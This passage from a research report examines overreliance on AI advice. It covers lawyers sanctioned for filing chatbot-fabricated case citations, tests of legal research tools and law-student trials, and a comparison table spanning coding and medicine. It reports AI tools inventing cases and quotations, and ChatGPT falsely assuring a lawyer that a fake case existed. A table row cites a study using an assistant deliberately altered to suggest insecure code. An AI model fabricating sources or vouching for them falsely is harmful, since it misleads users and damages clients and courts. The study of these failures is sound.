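Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, which a judge or an opponent can look up. When a lawyer asks a language model for supporting decisions, the model may fabricate a citation, either to a decision that does not exist or with a quotation that the decision does not contain. If the lawyer files the citation without checking it and someone notices, a judge may explain in a public order how it got into the filing. These orders show overreliance in ordinary professional work, whereas most of the medical evidence comes from experiments.

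### Mata v. Avianca

In February 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year time limit for suing under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Judge P. Kevin Castel's June 2023 sanctions order, *Mata v. Avianca*, describes what Schwartz did next.

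Schwartz practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT but never used it, and thought it was something like a "super search engine". He first told it to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" under the Convention ("tolled" means paused). ChatGPT replied with general statements and no cases. Schwartz then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. Castel quotes no research prompt in which Schwartz asked whether the argument was correct.

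Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing of 1 March 2023. LoDuca checked its style and grammar but read none of the cited cases, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. Schwartz had not seen the full text of the invented decisions either.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases and listed seven by name. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew the filing. The court ran its own search, failed to find several of the cases and ordered LoDuca to supply copies. On 25 April he filed an affidavit that Schwartz had written and attached excerpts from the decisions, six of which ChatGPT had made up.

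Anyone who read the excerpts had reason to suspect they were fake. The best-known one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim over a man's death and turns into a complaint by a different Varghese about an overbooked flight. It cites other decisions that do not exist and ends without a conclusion.

Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* and could not find it. His testimony does not make clear whether he searched before the March filing or only before the April affidavit, but either way he submitted the case without mentioning the search. He told the judge he had assumed the decision was unpublished or hard to access. In Skitka's terms, this is a commission error because he followed the machine despite contrary evidence.

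Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It answered that the case was real and available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases of US law. This is a poor check because the answer comes from the same source as the error. Schwartz may not have used it as a check, though, because he gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. His affidavit of 25 May suggested that he had asked before relying on the cases in court. On 6 June he said he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected that the case was not real.

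Castel attached the fake *Varghese* decision to his order as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the fake decision's full text at first and added links to the citations in it. Within days they replaced the text with an image that nobody could mistake for searchable case law.

### The duty to check, and why the sanction came later

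Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers and people who represent themselves are responsible for the documents they file. By signing, filing or "later advocating" a document, they certify that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, or in a serious argument for changing the law. They must have formed this belief "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

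A lawyer can lose an argument without breaking Rule 11, but a fake decision is not existing law, and Castel held that relying on one abuses the court process. Rule 11 also covers "later advocating" a document, so the duty continues after filing. A lawyer who learns that a cited case does not exist and leaves the filing in place is still advocating the document.

The standard of fault depends on who raises the problem. If an opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the document. After that, the court need only find that the lawyer acted unreasonably. If the judge acts alone, as Castel did, the court must find subjective bad faith, which means roughly that the lawyer knew of the problem or deliberately avoided learning of it.

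Careless research was therefore not enough to sanction Schwartz. Castel relied on the April affidavit, because by then Schwartz had strong signs that two of the cases did not exist and had avoided confirming it. He also relied on Schwartz's claim that ChatGPT had merely supplemented his research, when it was the only source of his substantive arguments. Castel found that LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing the March filing with no inquiry at all, and LoDuca had also lied about a vacation to get more time. The two men and their firm had to pay $5,000 and write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion.

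Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the problem in March or April. The overreliance happened in early March, but most of the sanctioned conduct came later, so a count of sanctions is a poor measure of how often lawyers accept bad advice.

### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of similar decisions from around the world. On 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184 decisions, including 1,492 from the United States, according to a guide by the legal data company Vaquill (2026). Earlier counts come from saved versions of the web page and from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about the list by Willison (2025).

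| Date | Decisions listed | Added per day since previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | – |
| Late January 2026 | 912 | about 3 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | about 5 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | about 5 |

Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) called the growth during 2025 an explosion. The list has grown at a roughly steady pace in 2026. These daily rates are approximate because Charlotin sometimes adds decisions months after a court issued them.

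Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* normally includes a case if a court or tribunal found, or implied, that someone relied on material that an AI had made up. An opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was unconfirmed, and calls this a judgment call. Most entries concern fake citations, but he also includes false quotations, misdescribed cases and other invented material.

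Not every entry records a sanction, and many of those from January 2026 record only a warning. In one Kansas case, Charlotin notes that the court had not established whether the brief contained invented material, and that his own citation-checking software found some. In another case, a California judge refused to punish a lawyer who had cited a nonexistent case from a Bloomberg Law report, because the mistake was inadvertent.

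Vaquill counted 885 US entries in Charlotin's data involving people representing themselves (59%) and 587 involving lawyers (39%). The split was about the same a year earlier. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. These entries matter more for judging human review as a safeguard, because lawyers are trained to read decisions and have a professional duty to verify them, while people representing themselves may not know how to look a decision up.

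### Which lawyers get caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn examined the US entries involving lawyers as of October 2025. After removing a duplicate and two cases that turned out to concern people without lawyers, she had 114 cases from June 2023 to 7 October 2025. She read the orders, identified the lawyers and looked up the size of their firms. Some filings involved more than one firm, so the total was 129 firms.

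| Size of firm | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 40% |
| 26 to 1,000 lawyers | 9 | 7% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 2% |
| Government offices | 2 | 2% |

The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and one appeared in four within 30 days.

Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical case involves a small practice, a plaintiff and ChatGPT. But small practices dominate the US legal profession, as she notes, so many of the firms in these cases would be small even if every lawyer were equally likely to file a fake citation. To show that lawyers in small firms file them more often, she would need the number of court filings by firms of each size, and ideally the number prepared with AI. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing, since they can afford database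 subscriptions and staff to check citations. Pfefferkorn sometimes had to guess whether a lawyer worked alone, though wrong guesses would probably not change the pattern.

There is less evidence about tools, since only 34 of the 114 orders named one. Of those, 18 involved some version of ChatGPT, six involved Westlaw's AI tools and three involved LexisNexis's, although Westlaw and LexisNexis sell specifically to lawyers. In Vaquill's larger and later sample, 117 of 587 lawyer entries named a tool, and about half of these mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model. ChatGPT is the best-known chatbot, so its share is weak evidence of how often it invents cases compared with other tools. Researchers have measured the error rates of legal research tools directly.

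### Other ways the check fails

In Mata, a lawyer mistook a chatbot for a search engine. That mistake has become a less plausible explanation for fabricated citations as the risk has become widely known, and later cases point to other problems.

*Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* began as a challenge to a London council. Haringey Law Centre had instructed a barrister in her training year, and the papers cited five decisions that do not exist. Regan (2025), in *The insider*, wrote after the first judgment that there was no accepted explanation of where they came from. A more senior court then considered contempt proceedings. The barrister denied using AI to prepare the papers. Sharp (2025), in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, concluded that she had either used it or deliberately included fake cases. The court decided against contempt proceedings and referred lawyers in the case to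 their regulators.

Sharp's judgment also covers a second case, against Qatar National Bank, in which a solicitor relied on legal research that his own client had done using AI. According to 11KBW (2025), the chambers of the barrister who represented the law centre, English courts will now be less forgiving of firms and chambers that fail to train and guide their lawyers.

When lawyers share work on a brief, it can also be unclear who is responsible for it. In many US federal cases, a firm from another state drafts a brief and a local lawyer files it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (November 2026) describes a Delaware brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute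 but took responsibility.

A second lawyer's signature adds protection against fake citations only if that lawyer opens the cited decisions. Suppose each of two lawyers would catch half of all fake citations. Together they would catch three quarters if they checked independently, but only half if the second trusted the first. LoDuca's signature added no protection in Mata because he trusted the other lawyer and did not open the decisions.

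Steven Feldman, a lawyer in the 2026 New York case *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, had several warnings. Judge Katherine Polk Failla recounts that Feldman, who represented a company accused of trademark infringement, filed a brief in June 2025 that cited at least 13 nonexistent cases and attributed false quotations to eight real ones. A lawyer for another defendant found the errors within two days, sent him a list and asked him to withdraw the brief. Feldman replied that he had given up an expensive database subscription and could not verify some citations. He then asked the other lawyer to check his new draft.

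The judge ordered Feldman to explain himself. In his reply, Feldman contrasted his conduct with that of the lawyers in *Mata*, and to support this he attributed a quotation to Castel's order. The quoted words do not appear in the order and came from an article about the case. In August he offered another brief, which cited a nonexistent decision called *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. He had meant to cite a real New York decision involving a different Himmelstein, which he had cited correctly earlier in the lawsuit.

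In February 2026 Judge Failla struck the filings of Feldman's client and entered default judgment, so the client lost without a ruling on the merits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) points out that the client may now have to sue Feldman for malpractice. In October, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, the judge ordered Feldman to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed the false citations.

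Lack of training cannot explain every case. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, November 2026) describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. After learning that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but kept his inaccurate account of the cases. The court fined him $2,500 and did not penalize the firm.

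### Penalties and new rules

Penalties now range from a reminder to the loss of the whole case.

| Court and date | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New York federal court, June 2023 (Mata) | Lawyers defended invented cases after warnings | $5,000, shared with the firm |
| Colorado disciplinary judge, November 2023 | Lawyer noticed the problem, did not tell the court and blamed an intern | Suspension, 90 days of it served |
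| Oregon federal court, December 2025 and March 2026 | Filing dropped the fake cases but kept the legal claims built on them | $110,204 |
| New York federal court, February 2026 (Flycatcher) | Lawyer filed false citations again after warnings | Default judgment against the client |
| Ninth Circuit appeals court, June 2026 | Lawyers corrected the errors without disclosing AI use | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |

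The largest penalties have grown, but most remain small. Of the 587 US lawyer entries in Vaquill's count, 158 list a dollar amount above $1, with a median of $3,000. A professional sanction is recorded in 116. Some judges are also stricter than others. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy appeal in which the majority of a Seventh Circuit panel reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for what he called "an astonishing number" of erroneous and even hallucinated citations.

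How a lawyer responds once fake citations are discovered often affects the penalty. In a February 2026 decision that Vaquill quotes, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that more openness would probably have reduced the sanction. A New York appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $5,000 over 23 fake citations, many of which he had filed after learning of the problem. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the court was not impressed by his defence that 90% of his citations were accurate. Leniency for openness encourages lawyers to admit errors quickly, but it also gives them less reason to check citations before filing, because they can expect a smaller penalty if they apologise.

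Several decisions from the summer and autumn of 2026 were harsher than the median. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings. A federal judge removed a California lawyer from a Massachusetts case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT had made up evidence, in this case police testimony.

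Courts disagree about whether they need new rules. UNC Law Library reports that in late May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring lawyers to verify in their filings that cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit considered a rule on certifying AI use but decided against it. The Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement, but only on the firm it had sanctioned. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, tells managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI and says the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task.

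A certification may remind a busy lawyer to check, but under Rule 11 a signature already certifies the filing. LoDuca had also declared under penalty of perjury that the March filing was true. A rule that requires lawyers to produce something is harder to satisfy with a signature alone. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes Shay Elbaum's proposal to require people to attach copies of any unpublished decisions they cite. This would have forced Schwartz to look for some of his cases before filing. It would not have covered *Varghese*, which he cited as a published decision, and his April affidavit shows that a lawyer can also attach generated text. A copy with a link to a court or legal database would be harder to fake.

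### What the count can and cannot prove

The number of decisions in Charlotin's database depends on three quantities:

listed decisions = F × e × d

The share of filings prepared with AI that reach a court with invented material cannot be calculated from Charlotin's count alone. This is because nobody has measured how many filings are prepared with AI, or what share of those with invented material a judge notices and discusses in a decision that Charlotin then finds.

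The database cannot show whether the error rate is rising. In an invented example, lawyers prepare 10,000 filings with AI, 2% contain a fake citation, and 10% of those lead to a listed decision, so the database gains 20 entries. A year later, lawyers prepare 20,000 such filings, 1% contain a fake citation, and 20% of those lead to a listed decision. The database gains 40 entries, although the error rate has halved.

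Detection has probably improved, because judges and opponents now know what to look for, software can check citations automatically, and readers send cases to Charlotin. But lists of detected cases differ. At the start of June 2026, his list had 1,058 US cases, while UNC Law Library found 889 on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw that carried a warning about unverified citations. The library adds that all such lists include only filings where someone was caught and a court reported it.

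The detected cases are also unlikely to be typical. An opponent who looks up a nonexistent case finds nothing, or a different case at the cited page. The opponent has to read a real decision and understand its argument to discover that a lawyer has misdescribed it. Social Science Space found that fabricated citations were the most common type in the database, perhaps partly because they are easier to catch. If AI tools invent fewer cases but keep misdescribing real ones, the number of entries could fall while harmful errors continue.

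It is also often uncertain whether AI caused the error. In 321 of the 587 entries for US lawyers, the tool is listed as "Implied", which suggests that the court inferred AI use from the mistakes. This limits the evidence from false quotations and misdescribed cases, because lawyers made such mistakes long before chatbots. But lawyers working without AI presumably almost never cited wholly invented decisions, since Castel called the situation in Mata unprecedented. Nearly all such citations therefore count as errors added by AI, even without the unaided comparison group that the medical studies needed.

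The database does show that hundreds of US lawyers have filed unchecked material. Looking up a citation takes little effort. Schwartz testified that he knew of free websites where he could look one up, and the *Himmelstein* decision that Feldman needed appeared at the top of a free Google Scholar search. Rule 11 requires the check, and opponents have every incentive to expose a lawyer who skips it, who then risks a fine, a suspension or a lost case.

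Publicity has not solved the problem. Willison had hoped that the news about Mata would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes. Three years later, US courts issued 361 decisions involving fabricated citations by lawyers in little more than nine months. The United States has more than a million lawyers, so nearly all of them may be checking nearly every citation, but there may also be far more errors that no opponent or judge has checked for.

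## Tests of legal research tools and of people who use them

To measure how often a tool gives wrong advice, researchers have to ask it a fixed set of questions and check every answer, because court decisions cannot show this rate. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested AI research tools this way, using products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw.

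Both companies had advertised their tools as a remedy for invented cases. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): the software searches a legal database for documents that seem relevant to the question, then passes them to a language model along with the question. The model can then draw on the text of real decisions when it writes an answer.

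### Commercial tools in spring 2024

Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not select questions that made the tools look bad. The questions fell into four groups:

- 80 general research questions, some of them from practice bar exams
- 70 questions about law that varies between courts or had recently changed
- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels
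- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion

The researchers tested Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI between 22 March and 22 April 2024. In a statement quoted by Price (2024) in *AI on Trial*, Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching cases and statutes. The company then gave the researchers access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which they tested in late May. That tool hallucinated about twice as often as the other two.

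An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim, even if the claim was true. For example, a correct answer that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage would count as a hallucination if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Refusals and correct answers without a citation counted as incomplete. The researchers graded every answer by hand. Another grader independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with 85% of the original grades.

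| Tool | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 62% | 17% | about 45% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 25% | 33% | about 44% |

Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate mainly because it did not give complete answers to most questions. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4, which had no database to search, hallucinated on 43% of the questions.

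These figures are not estimates of how often the tools err in ordinary legal work. Magesh and colleagues made the questions difficult on purpose, to test the companies' advertising, and nobody outside the companies knows what lawyers usually ask. The products have also changed since 2024, and the answers from Lexis+ AI were already changing during the test. But the tools also hallucinated often on general research questions, so the unusual questions do not explain the high rate.

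The tools performed best on questions with false premises. LLRX describes a chatbot's tendency to agree with a mistaken user as one of the most dangerous patterns in legal AI. In this test, this tendency contributed to at most 6% of any commercial tool's hallucinations.

### Real cases that do not support the claim

RAG makes invented cases such as *Varghese* less likely, because the tool links to documents in its database. The tool can still cite a real case for a claim the case does not support.

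In *Robers v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court considered how much a man convicted of mortgage fraud had to repay. The law reduces the amount by the value of any part of the lost property the victim gets back. The Court held that the lenders had not gotten back any of what they lost when they took the houses that secured the loans, because they had lost money, not houses. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite answer and cited *Robers* as the case that established it.

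A lawyer who looks up *Robers* will find a real Supreme Court decision on the right subject, and software that checks only whether a citation exists would approve it. Someone has to read the opinion and compare it with the claim to detect the mistake. Magesh and colleagues therefore consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated rules from overruled cases without citing the cases, which left the reader even less to check. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote the statement first and then omitted any citation that Westlaw's own system had flagged as bad law.

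Better search would fix only some of these errors. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool. Westlaw's tool often found useful documents but misread them. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations.

Newer software can both look up a cited opinion and read it. To test this, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and altered citations, quotations or descriptions of cases in half of them. They also added 300 model-written descriptions of real decisions. AI agents then looked for mistakes by searching the web and a free database of court opinions.

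| | Agent using GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors found | 84% | 63% |
| Share of warnings that were right | 41% | 76% |

The GPT-5 agent found 83% of the misdescribed cases, so a checker that reads opinions can catch many errors that a simple lookup misses. But most of its warnings were false alarms, even though about a quarter of the citations in the test material contained an error. False alarms would probably make up an even larger share of warnings in a careful brief, which would contain fewer errors.

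In Liu and colleagues' results, the GPT-5 agent found only 53% of wrong page numbers. This suggests that wrong page numbers are harder to detect than misdescribed cases, which Liu and colleagues conclude are the hardest. A better model would not fully solve the problem, because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

### Newer error rates

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, tested three smaller legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) in July 2025. LLRX reports that they answered 78% to 81% of questions accurately. ChatGPT with web search scored 80%, and lawyers scored 69%. The test did not include Westlaw or LexisNexis, and it used different questions, so it cannot show whether those companies' tools have improved since 2024. If the tools are more accurate than lawyers on such questions, lawyers who overrule them run the same risk as physicians who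 overrule a stronger model.

Ordinary chatbots have not steadily improved at citing cases. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or its name belonged to a different case. The share of false citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, but was 6.57% with GPT-5.1. These figures do not include real cases cited for claims they do not support.

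These rates look much lower than those of Magesh and colleagues partly because they apply to single citations, whereas Magesh and colleagues graded whole answers. If each citation has probability p of being false, and the errors are independent, then in a document with n citations

probability of at least one false citation = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a document with ten citations, this gives a 12% chance of at least one error with the GPT-4o model and 49% with GPT-5.1. In practice, errors probably cluster in certain documents, so fewer documents would contain one. Newer models also tend to cite more cases per document, and lesser-known ones, so a lawyer has more to check.

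LLRX describes a 2025 experiment in which hallucination rates also varied by location. General-purpose models given the same scenarios hallucinated in 45% of answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that the few academic studies of legal AI measure such different things that lawyers cannot use them to predict how a tool will perform on a particular matter.

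### Law students with and without AI

To find out how many errors remain after a person has used the advice, researchers have to test people as well as software. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues studied this in a randomized trial with 127 law students in October 2024 (*AI-Powered Lawyering*, 2026). An earlier trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently (*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

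The new trial tested two other kinds of tool. Vincent AI, from the legal publisher vLex, retrieves legal sources and also writes prompts for the user. OpenAI's o1-preview is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, and it had no legal database. Every student received training and completed six assignments, two with each tool and two without AI:

- an email to a client
- a legal memo
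- an analysis of a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit
- a nondisclosure agreement
- a motion to consolidate, which asks a court to combine cases
- a persuasive letter about an agreement not to compete

The researchers rotated the tools so that a third of the students did each assignment under each condition. Graders who did not know the condition scored the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism. The overall quality score was the average of these five scores. Students reported how long they spent on the work.

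The table combines figures from the 2025 preprint, as reported in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) and Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*.

| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in overall quality, on four assignments | – | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% |
| Time saved, on five assignments | – | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |
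| Invented items in the submitted work | 4 | 3 | 11 |

Neither o1-preview nor Vincent AI improved the nondisclosure agreement. Much of the gain on other assignments came from clearer, better organized and more professional writing, although o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments. Neither tool consistently made the work more accurate, and Vincent AI made it less accurate on one assignment. A supervisor who judged the work by its polish could therefore have overestimated how much the tools improved it.

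In a questionnaire afterwards, the students rated o1-preview more useful for speed and Vincent AI more useful for quality, though o1-preview had produced the larger gains in quality.

Invented material was rare in every condition. If all 127 students finished their assignments, each condition produced 254 pieces of work, and invented material appeared in at most 1.6% of them without AI, 1.2% with Vincent AI and 4.3% with o1-preview. At those maximum rates, o1-preview's rate was 2.8 percentage points higher than the rate without AI, but a difference of that size could be due to chance (p is about 0.11 by Fisher's exact test). The result for Vincent AI is encouraging, but there were too few cases to rule out a modest increase.

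The researchers registered the trial as *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024) in December 2024, about six weeks after it ended. The registration therefore cannot confirm that they chose their outcomes in advance, unlike the registration by Magesh and colleagues, which can confirm this for their questions.

The counts also don't measure how well the students checked the advice. Three invented items with Vincent AI could mean that the tool rarely invented anything, or that it often did and the students removed most of it. The researchers would have had to compare the tool's output with each student's submission to tell which.

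### Practising lawyers

A newer trial came from the University of Minnesota in April 2026. It also used law students, about 100 according to Midwest Frontier AI. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) concludes from the trial that AI can help with specific, well-defined tasks but may do harm when it replaces careful reasoning.

Evidence about lawyers at work comes mostly from accounts of single incidents. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study with public defenders, one lawyer complained that the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools often cite cases that do not support their statements. The lawyer described checking an answer about whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity and finding that the cited case did not support it. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions an October 2026 federal case in which a person who wrote several filings admitted taking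 legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Interviews tend to bring up errors that lawyers caught, because people cannot describe the ones they missed.

In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a survey of 380 Indian law students, those who had come across a fabricated citation reported checking AI output more often. Seeing one may make people more careful, but students who check more are also more likely to find fabricated citations, and the survey cannot show which came first.

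Related experiments have tested how judges use software that scores the risk of releasing a defendant. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews this research and finds no sign that judges over-rely on the scores. The first randomized field trial, with 1,891 cases, found no effect on its main outcomes. These scores are statistical predictions, though, so a judge can disagree with one without having to check whether a persuasive legal argument misstates its source.

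None of the studies described here shows how often practising lawyers catch a language model's errors when they check. The missing figure matters because

wrong answers that remain = h × (1 − k × c)

where h is the share of the tool's answers that are wrong, k is the share of those wrong answers that the lawyer checks, and c is the share of the checked errors that the lawyer catches. Magesh and colleagues measured h for particular products and questions. Many of the court orders concern lawyers who checked nothing, so they say little about c.

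Suppose 17% of answers are wrong and the lawyer checks 90% of the wrong ones. If checking always works, 1.7% of all answers remain wrong. If checking catches only half of the errors in the answers checked, about 9.4% remain wrong. Checking should catch nearly all invented cases, since a search for them finds nothing. For cases like *Robers*, the share caught depends on how carefully the lawyer reads and how well they know the subject.

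An experiment could measure c by giving one group of practising lawyers research answers with planted errors of both kinds and having another group answer the same questions unaided. The researchers would also need to record which cited cases each lawyer opened, to separate errors the lawyers never checked from errors they missed despite reading the case.

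## What decides whether wrong advice is caught

The studies in the three fields used different people, models and comparisons, so their results do not combine into one rate of overreliance. The table compares the main studies.

| Study | Participants | Model | Comparison | Main result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47 people, mostly students | codex-davinci-002 | With and without advice | Less secure code on four of five tasks, not significant after correction | Possible overreliance |
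| *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* | 30 professional developers | Assistant altered to suggest insecure code | With and without the altered tool | More insecure code with the tool | Overreliance |
| Jost and colleagues | 159 developers, mostly freelancers | Free and paid Gemini | With and without advice | No significant difference in security | Neither |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professional developers | Copilot with GPT-4o | With and without advice | More working code, none of it fully secure in either condition | Neither |
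| Goh and colleagues (diagnosis) | 50 physicians | GPT-4 | With and without advice | Gain of 2 points, not significant | Neither |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 103 clinical officers | GPT-4o | Expert review of 1,000 red alerts | Officers ignored some or all of a sound warning in at least 44% | Underreliance |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 trained physicians | GPT-4o | Altered and unaltered advice | 14 points lower with errors in half the cases | Probable overreliance |
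| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | CORA | Before and after advice | Added error of 18.5 points, but better average accuracy | Both |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 physicians | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Same suggestions hidden and shown | 17 points more matches with wrong diagnoses, not significant | Possible overreliance |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | 127 law students | Vincent AI and o1-preview | With and without advice | Better work, with few invented items in any condition | Neither |
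| Charlotin's database | Lawyers in 587 US entries | Mostly unnamed | None | Lawyers filed invented or false material | Overreliance at an unknown rate |

The clearest evidence of both over-reliance and under-reliance comes from studies that examined how people responded to particular pieces of advice. Studies that compared finished work with and without ordinary advice mostly found neither problem, partly because help and harm cancel out in an average. The table therefore can't be used to rank programmers, physicians and lawyers by how much they over-rely on advice, but the fields do differ in how hard their errors are to catch.

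### Why people skip easy checks and run the wrong ones

A simple model of the decision to check is that checking pays when

chance the advice is wrong × chance the check finds the error × loss to the person > cost of the check

A more accurate language model can weaken the incentive to look for its remaining errors. Looking up a citation takes a minute or two and exposes almost every invented case. Suppose the lookup takes $10 of a lawyer's time, a false citation has a 10% chance of leading to a sanction, and the fine is $3,000, the median in Vaquill's count. At the 6.57% rate of false citations that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson measured for GPT-5.1, the expected fine is about $20 per unchecked citation, more than the cost of the lookup. At the 1.23% rate they measured for a GPT-4o model, it is less than $4, and a lawyer who thought only of the fine would skip the check. People rarely make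 this calculation, but it helps explain why some lawyers skip such a quick check.

The 10% figure is invented, and real lawyers also risk their reputations and licenses. Many probably never weigh the risk. Schwartz thought ChatGPT was a search engine, so he had little reason to expect it to invent cases. Writing a brief doesn't force a lawyer to look up the cases either, because a brief with a fake citation still looks finished.

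Programmers usually run their code, but an ordinary test checks whether the code works, not whether it is secure. All 44 connection programs in the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues would have passed such a test.

People also discover some errors sooner than others. Avianca's lawyers reported the missing cases within two weeks, whereas a security flaw can stay hidden until someone exploits it. In primary care, most patients recover anyway, so a clinician may never learn that a treatment was wrong. People who rarely discover their errors have little chance to learn which advice to distrust.

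Catching wrong advice also depends on whether users could have done the task alone. Fewer than half of the developers without Copilot finished the OAuth task, so many of those who had Copilot were probably reviewing code they could not have written. However, checking can be much easier than doing the work. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which explanations reduced overreliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem. A lawyer can look up a case that a tool cites even if they could not have found it themselves, but they have to understand the law to notice that a tool has misread *Robers*.

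Finally, the person who checks the advice often does not bear most of the loss if it is wrong. Feldman paid nearly $39,000, but his client lost the lawsuit. Insecure code can expose its users' data, and a wrong diagnosis can harm the patient. In most of the experiments nobody bears a loss, which may make participants less careful than they would be at work.

### When explanations make wrong advice more convincing

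An explanation could make advice easier to check by giving the user reasons to examine. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 623 members of the public in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. Each person judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An image-recognition model also diagnosed each photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on 10 and wrong on two.

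Participants saw the model's diagnosis in one of four formats. The table shows how their accuracy changed from their own first answer to their answer after seeing the diagnosis.

| Format | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with a confidence figure | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map of important image regions | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
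| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
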